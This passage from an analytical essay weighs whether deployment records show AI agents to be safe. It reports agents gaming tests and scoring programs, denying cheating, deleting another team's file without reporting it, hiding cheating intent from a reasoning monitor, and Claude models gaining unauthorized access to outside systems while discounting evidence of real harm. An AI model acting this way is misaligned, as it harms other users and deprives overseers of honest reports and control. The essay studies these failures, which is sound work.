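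Casper's argument is therefore strongest for general tools that search for bad behaviour, and Christiano largely agreed about those. Such tools might also be able to find faults that a system is hiding, but success with cars would not show that they can, because nobody has found such a fault in a car.

### A language model goes through the cycle

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) offers a better test than Waymo. It describes a model trained to work alone for long periods. During limited use by staff, the model did things that its users had not wanted and that existing tests had not predicted. OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from the incidents. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this one to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's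 actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and several weeks later had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

OpenAI concludes that the episode supports iterative deployment, since no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. This seems right, and the episode is more relevant evidence than a robotaxi's crash rate, because the model was a general-purpose system that had pursued its tasks in ways the company did not want. Iterative deployment worked here, but under favorable conditions. Few people had access, the company was watching closely, and it could see the failures it describes.

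### What a clean record can establish

Several weeks without a serious incident is reassuring, but how much it proves depends on what else could have produced the same record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks a new system could be any of three kinds. The developer checks it on many tasks and finds nothing wrong. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each kind H:

P(H | clean record) = P(H) × P(clean record | H) / P(clean record)

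Here the probability of a clean record is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696.

| Kind of system | Probability before | Chance of a clean record | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the intended aim and is reliable | 60% | 99% | 85% |
| Behaves well only where checked | 10% | 99% | 14% |
| Plainly faulty | 30% | 1% | Under 1% |

The clean record almost rules out a plainly faulty system, which raises the probability of a system that behaves well only where checked from 10% to 14%. A system with the intended aim is still six times as likely as that one, because both were equally likely to pass. More checks of the same sort would not change those odds.

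Karnofsky repeats an analogy with the same structure from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, based only on an interview or a trial period. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child in the short run, and some want to steal the money. A competent thief would do as well in the trial as an honest manager.

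The same reasoning applies to using Waymo as evidence for iterative deployment. One hypothesis is that iterative deployment works on any AI system, even one that hides its failures. Another is that it works only when failures are visible and limited. Waymo's cars would get safer under either hypothesis, so their 82% reduction in injury crashes doesn't favor one over the other. The reduction is strong evidence against a third hypothesis, that learning from deployment fails even for ordinary faults in complicated machines.

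This argument assumes that the bad system behaves well everywhere the developer looks, which many systems with a wrong goal could not do. A system that has misgeneralised its goal isn't trying to pass the checks, so it will fail once following the feature it learned no longer achieves the intended goal, as the CoinRun agent did when the experimenters moved the coin.

Long unsupervised operation in varied conditions creates many such opportunities. Suppose a robotaxi has learned to stop only at junctions with a painted line, and that one trip in 1,000 includes a stop sign without a line, where the car would drive through and the logs would show it. The chance of a clean record over n trips is

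(1 − 0.001)ⁿ,

which is about 5% after 3,000 trips. If a car with the intended goal would almost certainly have kept a clean record, the evidence favours it by about 20 to 1, and odds of six to one become 120 to one. At half a million trips a week, Waymo's fleet makes 3,000 trips in about an hour.

The trips have to be varied, since 3,000 journeys past the same painted lines would reveal nothing, and somebody has to examine the logs. Most importantly, the calculation requires that revealing situations occur regardless of the system's goals. If a system misbehaves only when it predicts that it can get away with it, and no such occasion has arisen, its chance of failing on any trip so far has been zero, and its record would be clean however large n was. Software that plans about eleven seconds ahead has little ability to wait for such an occasion, so mileage is better evidence about a robotaxi's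 goals than the same amount of experience would be about a more capable system's.

A commenter on Christiano's post asked how he would judge whether GPT-4 could kill everyone, and he described in reply what better evidence might look like. He was reassured mainly because GPT-4 wasn't capable enough. For a model that was capable enough, he would measure whether it ever shifted abruptly to new ways of gaming its reward, and would be more confident in one that reliably did not. If its training could plausibly lead it to try to take over, he would probably put the burden of proof on the developers, who would have to explain what experiments they had done and how likely those experiments were to detect the problem if it existed.

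## Do the failures of AI agents resemble car crashes or divergent goals?

The Waymo argument assumes that general-purpose AI systems fail differently from cars. If their failures also come mostly from factual errors and erratic behaviour, Waymo's experience applies to them better than the argument implies. AI agents are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. By 2026 they were in wide use, and several groups had measured how they fail.

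For each finding, we can ask whether the system could have done what people wanted, and whether it represented what they wanted, meaning that it held that information in a form that could affect its choice. If the system could not have done what people wanted, it lacked competence. If it could have, but had the wrong idea of what they wanted, it resembles Christiano's shopper, who bought apples for an employer who preferred oranges. If it could have, and had the right idea, it was apparently pursuing something else.

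### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", whose actions further no goal at all. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They usually ran a model at least 30 times on each question and split its error into two parts:

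error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. The researchers defined error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose two coding agents each fail one test in ten, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0. Agent A always fails the same test and passes the other nine. All of its error is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. Agent B fails every test in a tenth of its attempts. Its average score on each test is 0.9, which gives

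bias² = (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01

variance = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

error-incoherence = 0.09 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 90%.

The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. They answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repaired real software (SWE-bench), and answered questions about how an advanced AI should behave. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

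The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became more consistent, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In the optimiser experiment, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. The researchers take this to mean that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. They predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like an industrial accident but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

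### Would incoherent agents be like robotaxis?

If this prediction is right, the robotaxi comparison fits better. Random errors would show up in realistic tests about as often as in use, so a long clean record would be good evidence of safety, as it is for a car. Familiar engineering remedies would also help. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Waymo's research planner similarly sampled 128 paths and favoured one that lay close to the others. An agent cannot average over attempts once it has deleted a file, but it could compare several plans before acting.

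However, many robotaxi failures are consistent. Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions every time it reclassified the object, and seven Waymos drove into closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day. By this measure, a car that never detects a chain across a driveway makes a perfectly coherent error. High bias doesn't show that a system has a wrong goal, because consistently failing to detect something also produces high bias.

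Hägele and colleagues further divide bias into the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their experiments because the tasks had clear right answers. They worry that it would be the main source of error wherever the objective was badly specified, since the other errors shrink as models improve. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about badly specified objectives.

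Critics have attacked the measure itself. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it rarely errs, while a rock would count as extremely coherent. Similarly, if Agent B improved until it failed only one attempt in 100, its error-incoherence would rise from 90% to 99%. The ratio describes the mix of errors but not their number or seriousness, and a small consistent error could do more harm than a large random one.

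The same critique objects that the paper comes close to assuming that no systems are deceptive. A model that answered correctly because it recognised a test would show no bias in that test. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments don't determine the conclusion. For example, a confused model may both reason for longer and answer less consistently, in which case the length did not cause the inconsistency. These objections also matter outside the field, because Tech Policy Press expected the paper's claim to enter debates about AI governance.

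The two-part test gives no clear answer for these errors. A model that solves a problem in 20 of 30 attempts evidently can solve it, and it presumably represents that its users want the right answer. Yet it would be odd to say that it was pursuing a wrong answer in the other ten. We should attribute a different aim to a system only if its failures have some consistent direction, and separating bias from variance helps us tell whether they do.

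### How often agents cheat

Cheating has such a direction, because it makes an unfinished task look finished. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, in which each of 20 models attempts 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect.

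| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are too imprecise to rank models with similar scores reliably. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to sampling error. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself.

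These rates show that many agents cheat often, but they don't show whether an agent knew its user didn't want what it was doing. In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The logs would have to show whether the agent registered that the file was in use. If it didn't, the failure resembles a car failing to detect a pedestrian, although a careful assistant would have checked, and this one presumably could have. If it did, it put finishing the task above the other team's work.

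The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. Its cybersecurity tasks have clear rules and an intended route to the solution. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in that study used shortcuts or actions that the rules prohibited, and the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%.

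CyberScoop reports that the models did not acknowledge that they were cheating, and that when users challenged them, fewer than half said it was wrong. A model might deny cheating because it had misunderstood the rules, or because it was justifying something it knew was against them, so the second half of the test again has no clear answer. But AISI also found no link between a model's ability and its tendency to cheat, and its researchers blamed training methods instead. This is evidence against treating cheating as simply a lack of competence, because more capable models should then cheat less, just as better detection reduces collisions.

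Outside tests, people complain more about overeager or destructive agents than about reward hacking. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model sorted the reports into overlapping categories, putting 43% under "overeagerness", 17% under destructive actions and 6% under reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and a user who complains about an overeager agent may never have told it where to stop.

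### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives better evidence about what the agents represented, because their instructions stated the rule. Across 17 experiments, Vaid gave about 20,000 agents programming problems, each with one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault.

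Many of the agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. What they saw there made a great difference:

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with an empty record and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
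| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record after an AI reviewer had checked it, nearly always marked rejected | 34% |

These agents could have done what the instructions asked, since the same model followed the rule 93% of the time when working alone. Once agents had seen an accepted cheat, their cheating no longer looked like random error. If every problem was equally tempting, the arithmetic used for Agent B attributes 93% of the rule-breaking by lone agents to variance, but only 6% of it among agents that had seen the accepted cheat. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so whether its failures look random or goal-directed can depend on what it has just read.

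It is less clear whether the agents still considered the rule binding. Vaid's first explanation is that they took the acceptance of a cheat as permission, and many said so in their written reasoning. In one small open model, Vaid also measured an internal signal of permission, on a scale from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for an agent told that cheating was allowed. Seeing an accepted cheat produced a score of 0.49. On this explanation, the agents resemble an employee who reads a rule in the handbook, sees the manager approve a breach of it, and wrongly concludes that the employer doesn't care about the rule.

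Permission cannot explain why a third of agents cheated after a reviewer had rejected their teammate's cheat. Vaid's other explanation is that the record showed them how to do it. If so, some agents had been honest only because they didn't know how to cheat, and they already aimed to pass the test by any available means. But when Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, the number that cheated rose only from 4 to 12 out of 60, so neither explanation seems sufficient alone.

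Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Capable models in teams therefore do not inevitably cheat, though Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the setting. The habit was also short-lived. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

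An AI agent can pick up a bad habit from its surroundings and lose it when the conversation ends. Testing agents one at a time would miss the habit. A Waymo, by contrast, doesn't learn to run stop signs by watching another car do so, and a bad weight in its cost function stays there until engineers replace it.

Attempts to fix an AI agent can also teach it to hide its misbehavior, which no robotaxi repair is known to have done. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read agents' written reasoning and detected cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained the agents heavily on that reward, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed their intention.

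### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the test environment connected to the internet.

The incidents at first resemble the Cruise dragging, in which software did something terrible because it had one fact wrong. Anthropic took a similar view in July, calling them closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it changed its mind and identified two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

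Anthropic reached this view partly by replaying the incidents with altered evidence, much as an engineer would replay the stop-sign case. The models responded differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. This resembles a competence failure, since correcting the fact often corrected the behaviour, although the model had almost never questioned its assumption.
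- **An internal research model** checked whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a copy. When it realised its mistake, it stopped. In most replays, however, it carried on, so the original outcome may have been lucky.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Stronger evidence to the contrary made it more likely to mention possible real harm but barely changed what it did, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

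Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify. It could have stopped, since it did so in some replays. It also had enough information to recognise that the system was real, since separate copies of the model were much more likely to do so when they saw the same evidence without the preceding events. Measurements of its internal activity gave weak evidence that its statements did not always match its internal state. But unambiguous evidence did stop it, which should not have happened if it were entirely indifferent to the truth. Its conduct fits a system that gives too much weight to finishing the task and interprets doubtful evidence in ways that let it continue.

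People also let what they want influence what they believe, and we usually blame them for it. A driver might speed past a school after deciding, on thin evidence, that the children have gone home. That is a factual error, but the driver made it partly because he wanted to get home sooner. The two-part test depends on a system's beliefs being separate from its goals. When its goals shape its beliefs, we can't use the test to tell which of them failed.

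Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence. In this respect, the incidents resemble a planner that undervalues stopping more than a system with secret plans. Even so, Mythos 5's reasoning would have misled one of the company's new monitors into treating the environment as simulated. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would do in a real system.

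A separate incident occurred during AISI's tests of Mythos 5, for which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between treating such events as security failures and seeing them as an alignment crisis. The two readings are compatible. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its four incidents, and also that Claude should behave well when other safeguards fail. Similarly, an attentive safety driver in Tempe might have saved Elaine Herzberg's life, but Uber's software would still have needed fixing.

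### Safe because of good aims or because of limited ability?

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. In October, the evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. METR also thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were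 one.

The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

METR's incident records also suggest that agents have had limited ability to escape detection. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combine overreach with deception, and in five the agent took steps that might have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them.

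For the catastrophic actions that METR considered, the first half of the test has to be reversed to whether the models could have done what people *didn't* want. METR concluded that they probably couldn't, so the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about the models' aims. Greater ability makes a car with a sound cost function safer, but an agent that is safe mainly because it can't yet cause a catastrophe loses that protection as it improves. Its developers then have to rely on alignment training and safeguards, which METR gave less credit for the models' safety.
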